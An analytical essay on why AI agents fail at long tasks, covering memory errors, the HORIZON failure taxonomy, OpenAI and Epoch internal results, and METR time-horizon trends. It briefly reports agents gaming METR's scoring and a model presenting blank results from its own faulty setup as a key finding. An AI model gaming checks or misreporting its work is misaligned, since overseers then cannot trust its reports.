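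In the same paper's tests on 25 circuit-design tasks, carrying memory from one task to the next contributed little. GPT-6-Astra's average reward was 0.267 without lasting memory, 0.413 when the harness erased memory between tasks, and 0.440 when the harness kept it. Across the three models, only 8% to 16% of memory's benefit came from earlier tasks.

A longer context window also looks like a fixed benefit. On 42 *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 with a million-token window led the 200,000-token version by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. If the longer window had helped the agent learn faster, the lead should have grown.

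The ByteDance researchers nevertheless explain their curve as a form of compounding. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that an agent has reached, their theory makes progress in log time proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). Progress speeds up at first because finished parts of a task help with others, then slows as less remains to be done. The fit is weak evidence for this theory because other S-shaped curves had almost the same average error, 0.40 points instead of 0.39, and one of them describes repeated attempts with no learning. The researchers also note that strong bottlenecks would break the pattern and produce long plateaus.

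Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, designed a more direct test of learning across tasks. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have cryptic names, and scores higher if it needs fewer queries. The researchers run each agent twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every question:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

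Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history left in the context window. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it maintained itself. ACE, a system that distils experience into a playbook, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents learn from experience, but even the best result left about three-quarters of the possible improvement unrealised, and the dedicated memory systems did worse than keeping the whole history in context.

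These results fit part of Patel's thesis. Notes and summaries capture only some of what experience could teach, and their benefits mostly look fixed. None of the experiments shows that the benefits of learning through weight updates would compound. The clearest test would be to give new agents the procedures from one, two, four and eight earlier runs, and measure whether each doubling saves more steps than the last.

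### How stored errors spread

Storing experience also makes mistakes last longer. A wrong belief in the context window may disappear at the next compaction, but a wrong note can mislead every later session. A faulty procedure does damage each time the agent calls it. If a procedure killed the agent on 2% of calls, the agent would have about a 70% chance of dying within 60 calls.

Su and colleagues observed an agent that had inherited a procedure for digging horizontally. The procedure released the key for careful walking, and the agent traced its previous death in lava to that release and disabled the procedure. This one correction removed the danger from all later uses. Repairing a memory can therefore help much more than repairing a single action, provided the agent finds the fault.

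Memory faults can be hard to find because a wrong memory may look consistent. In the robot task that required a set number of swings, Zhang and colleagues found that 82 of 88 attempts succeeded when the stored count was right, but none of the 17 attempts with too low a count succeeded. In one of the hidden-cube tasks, the system had accepted all of its object tracks as reliable in 44 of 65 failures. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The database in their test changes halfway through the questions, so notes that were once correct can become wrong.

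An agent can also introduce errors by rewriting its notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly condensed past runs into written lessons. Their performance improved briefly or levelled off, then declined, sometimes below that of the same agents without memory. The runs were all useful, so the condensing caused the decline. Updates on one task overwrote lessons from another, and the same runs produced different memories depending on how they were ordered and grouped.

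The chain model also applies here, with rewrites in place of steps. If each rewrite introduces errors into 1% of the notes that are still correct, and the agent cannot recover the originals, half of the notes are wrong after 69 rewrites. In the shopping simulation WebShop, agents that kept the raw records of their runs did not show the decline.

Consolidation nevertheless helped GPT-6-Astra in *Minecraft*, where the agent reached 7 fewer milestones on the dragon task without it. One likely reason is that Su and colleagues' agents could always return to the original episodes. In one run, the agent had noted a sheep on a hillside and planned to go back for food. It enlarged the stored screenshot, saw that the animal was a wolf, and corrected the note.

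## Where agents fail, in logs and in real work

An agent may write a wrong note and fail hours later because it trusted the note, so the end of a log often doesn't show what went wrong. Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in more than 3,100 runs. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens short tasks in a controlled way, and a language model then reads each failed run and classifies what went wrong.

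### Making short tasks longer

HORIZON defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. This still counts as a short task even if an inefficient agent clicks 50 times to do it.

Depth extension lengthens a task by inserting steps that the agent cannot skip. It suits the operating-system and database tasks, where the starting state is fixed. For example, an agent that has to make a log file writable might first have to make it read-only and check that this worked. Breadth extension, which suits the web and robot tasks, joins several independent tasks into one. A web agent might have to report what customers think of a brush and the costs of the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order.

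A depth extension makes a task harder because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. With a breadth extension, a wrong answer about the brush doesn't affect the other two answers, but the agent has to keep track of all three requests and get them all right.

For the web and operating-system domains, Wang and colleagues extended tasks that GPT-5 mini had already solved, so that later failures would come from the added length. They ran GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 three times at each length. Success rates fell in all four domains, usually with a sharp drop after the first few extensions.

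The drop was steepest for a pair of simulated robot arms. GPT-5 mini succeeded 92.6% of the time at the shortest length, then 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer. Claude fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. If each length had added one independent part as easy as the first, the chain model would have predicted 86%, 79% and 74% for GPT-5 mini. The added parts must have been harder, or must have made each other harder. The rates are noisy, since each seems to come from only nine tasks, but the gap is too large for noise to explain.

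### Seven kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues sort failures into seven categories:

- Environment errors: the agent misses or mishandles a change in its surroundings, such as a page that has not finished loading.
- Instruction errors: the request is unclear, or the agent understands only part of it.
- False assumptions: the agent relies on something it never checked, such as a database column that does not exist.
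- Planning errors: the agent chooses the wrong steps, the wrong order or the wrong individual action.
- History error accumulation: later steps build on an early mistake.
- Memory limitation: the agent needs information that has dropped out of its context.
- Catastrophic forgetting: the information is still in the context, but the agent ignores it.

These are the results by domain:

| Domain | Runs | Success rate | Planning errors, as a share of failures | Other common failures |
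|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | 79.3% | False assumption 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | 94.9% | — |

Planning errors are the most common failure everywhere, but the category is very broad. It includes commands with syntax errors and correct plans that the agent carried out with the wrong tool settings, which would count as execution failures under the definitions used so far.

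The experiment's setup made the robot figure almost inevitable, because the plan was nearly the only thing the agent could get wrong. The prompt told the agent where every object was, the agent wrote its whole plan in advance, and a program carried the plan out. The agent never saw the results, so it could not misread or forget them.

The two models also failed in different ways. Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitation came second for GPT-5 mini, at 18.3%, but accounted for only 2.2% of Claude's failures. Environment errors came second for Claude, at 32.5%, and were its largest category on operating-system tasks, at 44.3%.

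### How far to trust the labels

Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs. Their kappa was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the categories were about as common in this sample as in the whole dataset, the experts disagreed on roughly a quarter of the runs.

The language model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84. This shows that the model could reproduce how one person classified failures, on 2% of the failures it went on to label, but not that its labels are more accurate than the experts'. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* raises the further problem that an AI judge shares the limitations of the AI workers it grades. For instance, a judge that cannot reliably operate 3D software won't open the project file and discover that a rendered image is a fake.

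The failure categories can be hard to tell apart. In one of HORIZON's example runs, the agent found the cost of a cancelled order, $365.42, but went to the video games page instead of reporting it, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. HORIZON classifies this run as history error accumulation. In another example, an agent read the same figure and also left for the video games page, but the paper attributes this to the agent forgetting the figure.

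Some labels depend on which category the judge considers first. Wang and colleagues' rule for labelling their examples is to check for environment errors, then for violations of an explicit constraint, and only near the end for forgetting. If a user wants only new products and the agent, after a long search, puts a refurbished one in the basket, this would count as an instruction error under the rule. But the paper uses the case to illustrate catastrophic forgetting.

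Some of the published shares also conflict. Instruction errors are reported as 25.9% of all failures on operating-system tasks. But they make up 23.4% of Claude's failures there and, if each failure has one label, at most 17.7% of GPT-5 mini's, so the combined figure can't be above 23.4%. In the main text, memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of failures, while the appendix's figures for the two models imply about 15%. The shares are good enough to show that planning errors, broadly defined, are common, but they can't support fine comparisons.

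### Does the mix change as tasks get longer?

Wang and colleagues' main conclusion is that agents fail at longer tasks for different reasons than at shorter ones, with planning and memory failures becoming dominant. In the summed-hazard model, each cause's share of failures stays the same at every task length, so if the shift towards memory failures is real, the hazard from memory must grow during a task, perhaps because the context window fills up. Better memory would then matter much more on a two-day task than on a two-hour one.

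However, the paper reports the share of each type of failure by domain and by model, not by task length. It shows that success falls as tasks get longer and that planning errors are common among the failures, but not that planning errors make up a larger share of failures on longer tasks.

The evidence for forgetting is weaker still. The paper concludes that catastrophic forgetting is one of two dominant bottlenecks, but in its appendix, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 2.5% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. The labelling rule may place some cases of forgetting in other categories, but if so, the counts still can't show that forgetting is dominant.

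### What a failure count says about a fix

Even perfect labels would be a poor guide to how much a fix would help, because some of the runs it rescued would fail later anyway. This problem grows with task length, as shown by the hypothetical agent from the summed-hazard model, which has a total hazard of 0.10 per hour, 40% of it from planning.

| Task length | Success rate now | Planning failures per 100 runs | Extra successes per 100 runs with perfect planning |
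|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 4 | 4 |
| 10 hours | 37% | 25 | 18 |
| 40 hours | 2% | 39 | 7 |

On one-hour tasks, nearly every run that failed because of planning would have succeeded with perfect planning. On 40-hour tasks, the log shows 39 planning failures, but 32 of those runs would have failed later for another reason. Failure counts are therefore most misleading on the long tasks that HORIZON was built to study.

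HORIZON's two models may show the same effect. Memory limitation ended about 12% of GPT-5 mini's runs and about 1% of Claude's. Yet Claude's overall success rate was only 6.5 points higher (39.9% against 33.4%), and environment errors alone ended about 20% of its runs. The comparison is rough because all the database and robot runs in the labelled data came from GPT-5 mini.

A count can also understate what a fix would achieve. Wang and colleagues stress that one run can involve several categories of failure, and that a bad plan sometimes stems from a forgotten constraint. Keeping track of constraints would then fix the plan, but a developer who reads "planning error" in the log would probably train the agent on more examples of good plans, which would not help. Oracle interventions are a stronger test than counts.

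### Would larger models be enough?

Wang and colleagues infer that "scaling base models alone is insufficient" and that developers should work on planning methods, memory and checks during execution.

HORIZON interprets the narrowing gap between its models on the longest tasks as a sign of diminishing returns from extra capacity, but any two agents' success rates converge as both approach zero. Suppose one agent has a 50% horizon of 4 steps and another has one of 8. In the half-life model, they succeed 50% and 71% of the time on 4-step tasks, a gap of 21 points. On 40-step tasks they succeed 0.1% and 3% of the time, a gap of 3 points, although the second agent can still handle tasks twice as long at the same success rate. HORIZON also doesn't vary model size, since it compares two mid-sized models from 2025 made by different companies.

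The second argument is that possible plans multiply as tasks lengthen, and that a bad early choice is difficult to undo. This explains well why long tasks are hard, but it doesn't show that a better model would choose badly more often. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, for example, larger models kept an accurate running total for longer than smaller ones.

The inference could still be right. *UltraHorizon*, a paper by Luo, Zhang and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also reports that simple scaling fails. Its agents explore three environments and must work out hidden rules by experiment. An average run takes more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens in the standard setting, and more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens in the heaviest. People scored much higher than the agents. HORIZON has no human comparison, so *UltraHorizon* is better evidence that something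 specific to agents, and not just task difficulty, is holding scores down.

Luo and colleagues find eight types of error and trace them to gaps in basic abilities and to what they call in-context locking, where the agent stays stuck on what is already in its context. In-context locking resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, and the early false beliefs that persisted in Asawa and colleagues' agents. HORIZON's closest category, history error accumulation, accounts for only one or two of its 1,995 failures. Such behaviour is unlikely to be a leading cause of failure in one set of tasks and almost absent from the other, so HORIZON's judge probably attributed failures to the original mistake, while Luo and colleagues attributed them to the agent's failure to move on from it.

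### Research tasks at OpenAI

Work inside a company lacks the clear goal and fixed scoring that benchmarks usually have, and the people who delegate it choose which tasks the agent gets.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they remain uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

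Success falls more slowly with task length in these figures than it would at a constant hazard rate, where 46% on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones instead of 35%. A Weibull curve through the two October figures would have a shape parameter *k* of about 0.43, close to the 0.37 for humans in METR's data. But this is weak evidence that agents' success now declines with task length as people's does, because researchers probably give agents long tasks only when they expect them to succeed. The lengths are also estimates, and errors in them would flatten the curve.

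The same choice affects the trend. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the doubling may come from researchers learning what to delegate. That part would still benefit someone who wants the work done, but it wouldn't be an improvement in the agent's abilities.

Success rates differ more between kinds of work than between the two lengths. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. This gap shows that the 46% average is a poor guide to how agents do on any one job. It doesn't isolate a particular ability, because monitoring tasks may be shorter or simpler.

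The gap also matters for projects that need both kinds of work. If the outcomes were independent, an agent would complete one task of each kind 20% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise this to only 25%, while perfect serving code would raise it to 79%. OpenAI made the general point in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). There, OpenAI described AI research as a chain in which a failure at any part can hold back the whole, and expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

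The September report also explains more explicitly how OpenAI measures success. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each task, and OpenAI excluded uncertain cases. The success rates therefore describe work that is fairly easy to check, which is probably the work that suits agents best. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention during the previous six months. An intervention could be anything from a reminder to a new plan, so the figure shows that agents needed human help but not which ability the human supplied.

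### Work at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work and graded them as it would its staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

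In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

No model fully completed a task, but that could happen even if the models weren't missing a particular ability. An agent that independently met each of ten requirements 65% of the time would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82%, it would meet all ten about 14% of the time. A real task's requirements are not independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues give the example of research planning, where the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that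 someone could run.

The models had trouble with judgment in both rounds. In October they did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graphic, while a human designer drew a simple chart. On the research tasks in November, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

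One case from October shows how such weaknesses combine. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In HORIZON's terms, this could be a planning error (the budget), a false assumption (that the budget was adequate) or history error accumulation (the conclusion built on both). Rerunning the experiment with a larger budget or checking why so many answers were blank would have exposed the mistake.

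### One weakness or several

Agents seem to have several weaknesses, judging by how their failures vary by task and model. They fail at serving code far more often than at monitoring. On operating-system tasks, GPT-5 mini mostly made planning errors, while Claude mostly misread its environment. In Yang and colleagues' workflow, the most valuable upgrade also depended on the domain.

But in many of these failures, the agent makes an error and then doesn't notice that something is wrong. One of HORIZON's operating-system agents saved a list of files with a command that prints nothing to the screen, then took the blank screen to mean that there were no files and answered zero. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it took its own faulty setup for a result. The first errors were different, but checking surprising results would have caught both. Models that rely on first attempts and prefer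 their own output are unlikely to do this. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop".

Failure logs tend to make poor error checking hard to see because they record the type of error but not whether the agent had a chance to catch it. Poor checking would raise the failure rate from planning, memory and perception errors, all three. If an agent became equally better at catching every kind of error, it could complete longer tasks, but each category's share of the failures would stay the same.

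Poor checking can't explain every failure, however. Code is among the easiest kinds of work to check, since an agent can run it, yet the success rate for serving code is only 25%. Perhaps its hardest requirements, such as speed under heavy use, are difficult to test within a task. It may also demand skills that the agents lack.

Two experiments described earlier come close to testing the idea. Knowing whether an action had worked helped Wei and colleagues' household agents more than exact information about the visible objects did, but most of the gap between the agents and people remained. In Deb and Krishnan's stock-management simulation, two agents noticed most of the hidden problems and then overspent on protection, so better checking alone would not have been enough. METR's judgment tasks, part of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*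 (2026), are also relevant.

A more direct test would rerun failed tasks from just after the first error and tell the agent only that something had gone wrong. If the warning helped agents recover from planning, memory and environment failures at similar rates, poor error detection would be a weakness common to all three. If it helped with only some kinds of failure, developers would still need a separate remedy for the rest.

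## The growth in task length from one model to the next

Failure logs describe agents at one moment. Results from many models over several years can show whether the different causes of failure have become less common together, because a major cause that stayed just as common would eventually hold back all further progress. The best-known results of this kind are METR's time horizons.

### From timed work to a fitted curve

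*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task while it times them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

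Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the outcomes:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, α rises with the model's ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time *t* doubles. The success rate is 50% when the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

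METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also wants long tasks that nobody could easily split up, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

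### A trend that depends on the tasks

The 2025 data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. These are the doubling times on the two suites:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
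| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision made progress since 2023 look faster partly because it lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The agreement in the first row only weakly confirms the older trend, because the comparison reuses old results and, as Zhao points out, the two suites share 155 tasks.

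METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that should take people far longer than any in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months, which is growth of ten times a year. The original plot showed a doubling every seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. Some news coverage gives the original doubling time as four months, which gives the impression that little has changed.

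The new doubling time of 110 days lies between the last two figures for Time Horizon 1.1. It is not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down since January, especially because the tasks have changed again.

### How exact the estimates are

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
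| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | — |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. But the top of the interval around its estimated horizon is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to 13 months of progress at the current pace. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks in the suite, and by May METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

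Human times are also least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too. One reason is the cost of timing people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

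Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under different assumptions about human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. METR suspects that its human times are instead too long, because the people it times know less about a project than those who work on it every day.

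If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, this could also distort the trend. Those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated growth in task length for recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### From 3 minutes to 30, and from 30 minutes to 5 hours

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could be steep at some task lengths and flat at others. In a second version, each task also had its own difficulty, which depended partly on its length and partly on chance.

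They compared these with METR's approach by dividing the tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three curves are nearly the same.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. This makes the step from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much easier than the next tenfold step. Nobody knows why the curve flattens there, but the time humans need for tasks of this length may be a poor guide to how hard they are for AI.

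This is a problem for anyone who measures improvements as multiples of the horizon. Suppose the ability needed for a 50% chance of success rises by half a unit between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by two units for every other tenfold increase in length. Improvements A and B each add half a unit of ability, and they don't interact.

| Starting horizon | With A or B alone | Both, if the multiples multiplied | Both, in fact |
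|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 53 minutes |
| 1.7 minutes | 3 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 30 minutes |

A and B look like strong substitutes in the first row and strong complements in the second, although the rows differ only in where the agent started. An experiment that reports horizons can therefore show an interaction that comes entirely from how difficulty relates to task length.

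METR's published horizons are probably less distorted than this because they are in effect ability scores expressed in minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian's second version also gives each AI model a single ability score. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R-squared of 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do.

Exponential growth in task length doesn't have to mean that gains build on one another. If each doubling of task length adds a fixed amount of difficulty, a model whose ability rises by a fixed amount every month will double its horizon at regular intervals. The ability score has no natural unit either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, draws a contrast with temperature, where one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale.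 No measure of AI capability has a unit like that, so whether progress is "exponential" depends on which measure is plotted. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than those in the suite, which go up to about 30 hours.

### What a steady exponential rules out

A smooth trend could come from many small gains, one general ability that improves all the others, or a few large advances that are hard to tell apart. The summed-hazard model, in which each ability contributes its own failure rate, helps narrow down these explanations.

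In that model, if one source of failure never improves, the horizon can grow at most by a factor of one divided by that source's share of the original failures. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on the same suite grew 91-fold, so causes of failure that hadn't improved at all could have accounted for at most about 1% of GPT-4's hazard rate. If they had accounted for 5%, the horizon could not have passed 70 minutes. If the model is roughly right, every major cause of failure on METR's tasks must have become much rarer in under three years.

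Advances, large or small, that reduce every kind of failure at once explain the steady doubling of task length much better than a series of breakthroughs that each fixed one ability. With four equal causes of failure, removing them one at a time would multiply the original task length by 1.3, then 2, then 4, with most of the growth at the end. For the length to double each time, the first fix would have to remove half of the original failures, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The causes could happen to have those sizes, but it would be a strange coincidence.

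This reasoning applies only to the abilities that METR's tasks require. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so an agent hardly needs to remember last week's work or learn how a particular client likes things done. This trend could have been just as fast even if continual learning had made no progress since 2023.

### Reasoning models and the change of pace

If large advances do happen, reasoning models should be the clearest example. Developers train them by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, this let the models carry out far more steps and, separately, stopped them from repeating their earlier errors.

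*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that this kind of training caused the faster growth since 2024. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so the change was not limited to METR's tasks. The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation, because OpenAI did not release the first public reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. But there were too few models to date the change precisely.

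The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and became harder to scale. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet. But a commenter on the post noted that the 80% horizons seemed to rise quickly up to o3 and then return to their earlier slope, which would suggest one large advance spread over several releases. Another commenter replied that some METR staff attribute the recent 50% figures partly to measurement noise, so the difference between the two horizons may not be real.

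Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) explains that a large increase in reinforcement learning might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was under four hours, even on METR's later, higher estimate. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Reasoning models may be best described as a general advance that developers could keep extending, which would appear as faster growth in task length instead of a single jump.

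More recent data from Anthropic could show either a faster trend alone or a jump followed by a smaller speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) graphs the company's models on a capability index. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the points and finds that they also fit quite well with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

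Jumps are also easy to miss in METR's own plot. The interval for Opus 4.5 spans two doublings, so a model one full doubling ahead of the trend would not stand out. But comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because all the models attempt largely the same tasks.

### One factor behind the scores

Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores look like good evidence for a single general ability. One number for each AI model and one for each task together predict success in METR's data about as well as anything else that has been tried.

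However, their method assumes a single ability and does not test for a second. Their data show that one number per model does not fully describe performance. A model's repeated attempts at a task agree closely, which implies that some models are particularly suited to certain tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had to add an extra term to allow for this.

A common factor can also reflect several mechanisms. Newer models have more computing power, more data and better training, so even if memory, planning and perception each improved for separate reasons, they would rise together across generations and a statistician would find one common factor. A better test would compare models released at about the same time. The work tasks that Hong set for Epoch AI come close to this. Claude Fable 5.2 clearly beat GPT-6.2 Astra on them despite a similar score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so models with similar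 scores can evidently differ in ways that matter to an employer.

### Tasks that depend on vision

METR compared several domains in 2025 and found similar exponential growth in domains other than software, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. One general ability would produce this pattern if each domain had its own obstacles that limited performance by a different amount. Separate efforts in each domain might also produce it if they happened to go equally well.

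The 50% horizon worked badly as a measure for questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between how long these tasks took people and how often AI models succeeded at them. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of work tasks. When the correlation is this weak, a 50% horizon means little, because a model may fail at a one-minute task and succeed at a one-hour one.

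Computer use falls in between. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 76% of the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for agents, compared with 57% of the medium tasks and 44% of the easy ones. Length and difficulty for people clearly matter, but only 11% of the tasks that people find easy were easy for agents. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of seeing and operating the screen, which even short tasks require.

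This is hard to explain if a single ability improves all the others equally. An agent that is far better at an hour of programming than at a minute of clicking has at least two abilities, which can be at very different levels. In a long job that needs both, the weaker one would set the limit, however quickly the software horizon doubled.

### Tasks that depend on judgment

The November update also included a few tasks whose answers no program can check. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, which METR's staff scored, and none was good enough for METR to use. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

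Models improved on the first task. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than what METR would need for its own research. These results can't show whether judgment is improving more slowly than programming, because there is no way to compare a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" with a tenfold gain in task length. They do show that models still fall short of the professional standard on these tasks. There are also very few of these tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

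One explanation, given in Newsroom America's summary, is that reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success. Code and mathematics provide that signal automatically, while choosing a research direction provides it only after months, if at all. If this training drives most of the trend, abilities that nobody can score quickly will improve only through gains that carry over from those that can be. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, calling the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

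Task horizons are also shorter for work inside the companies than on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate horizons at an 80% success rate. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results for comparable models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

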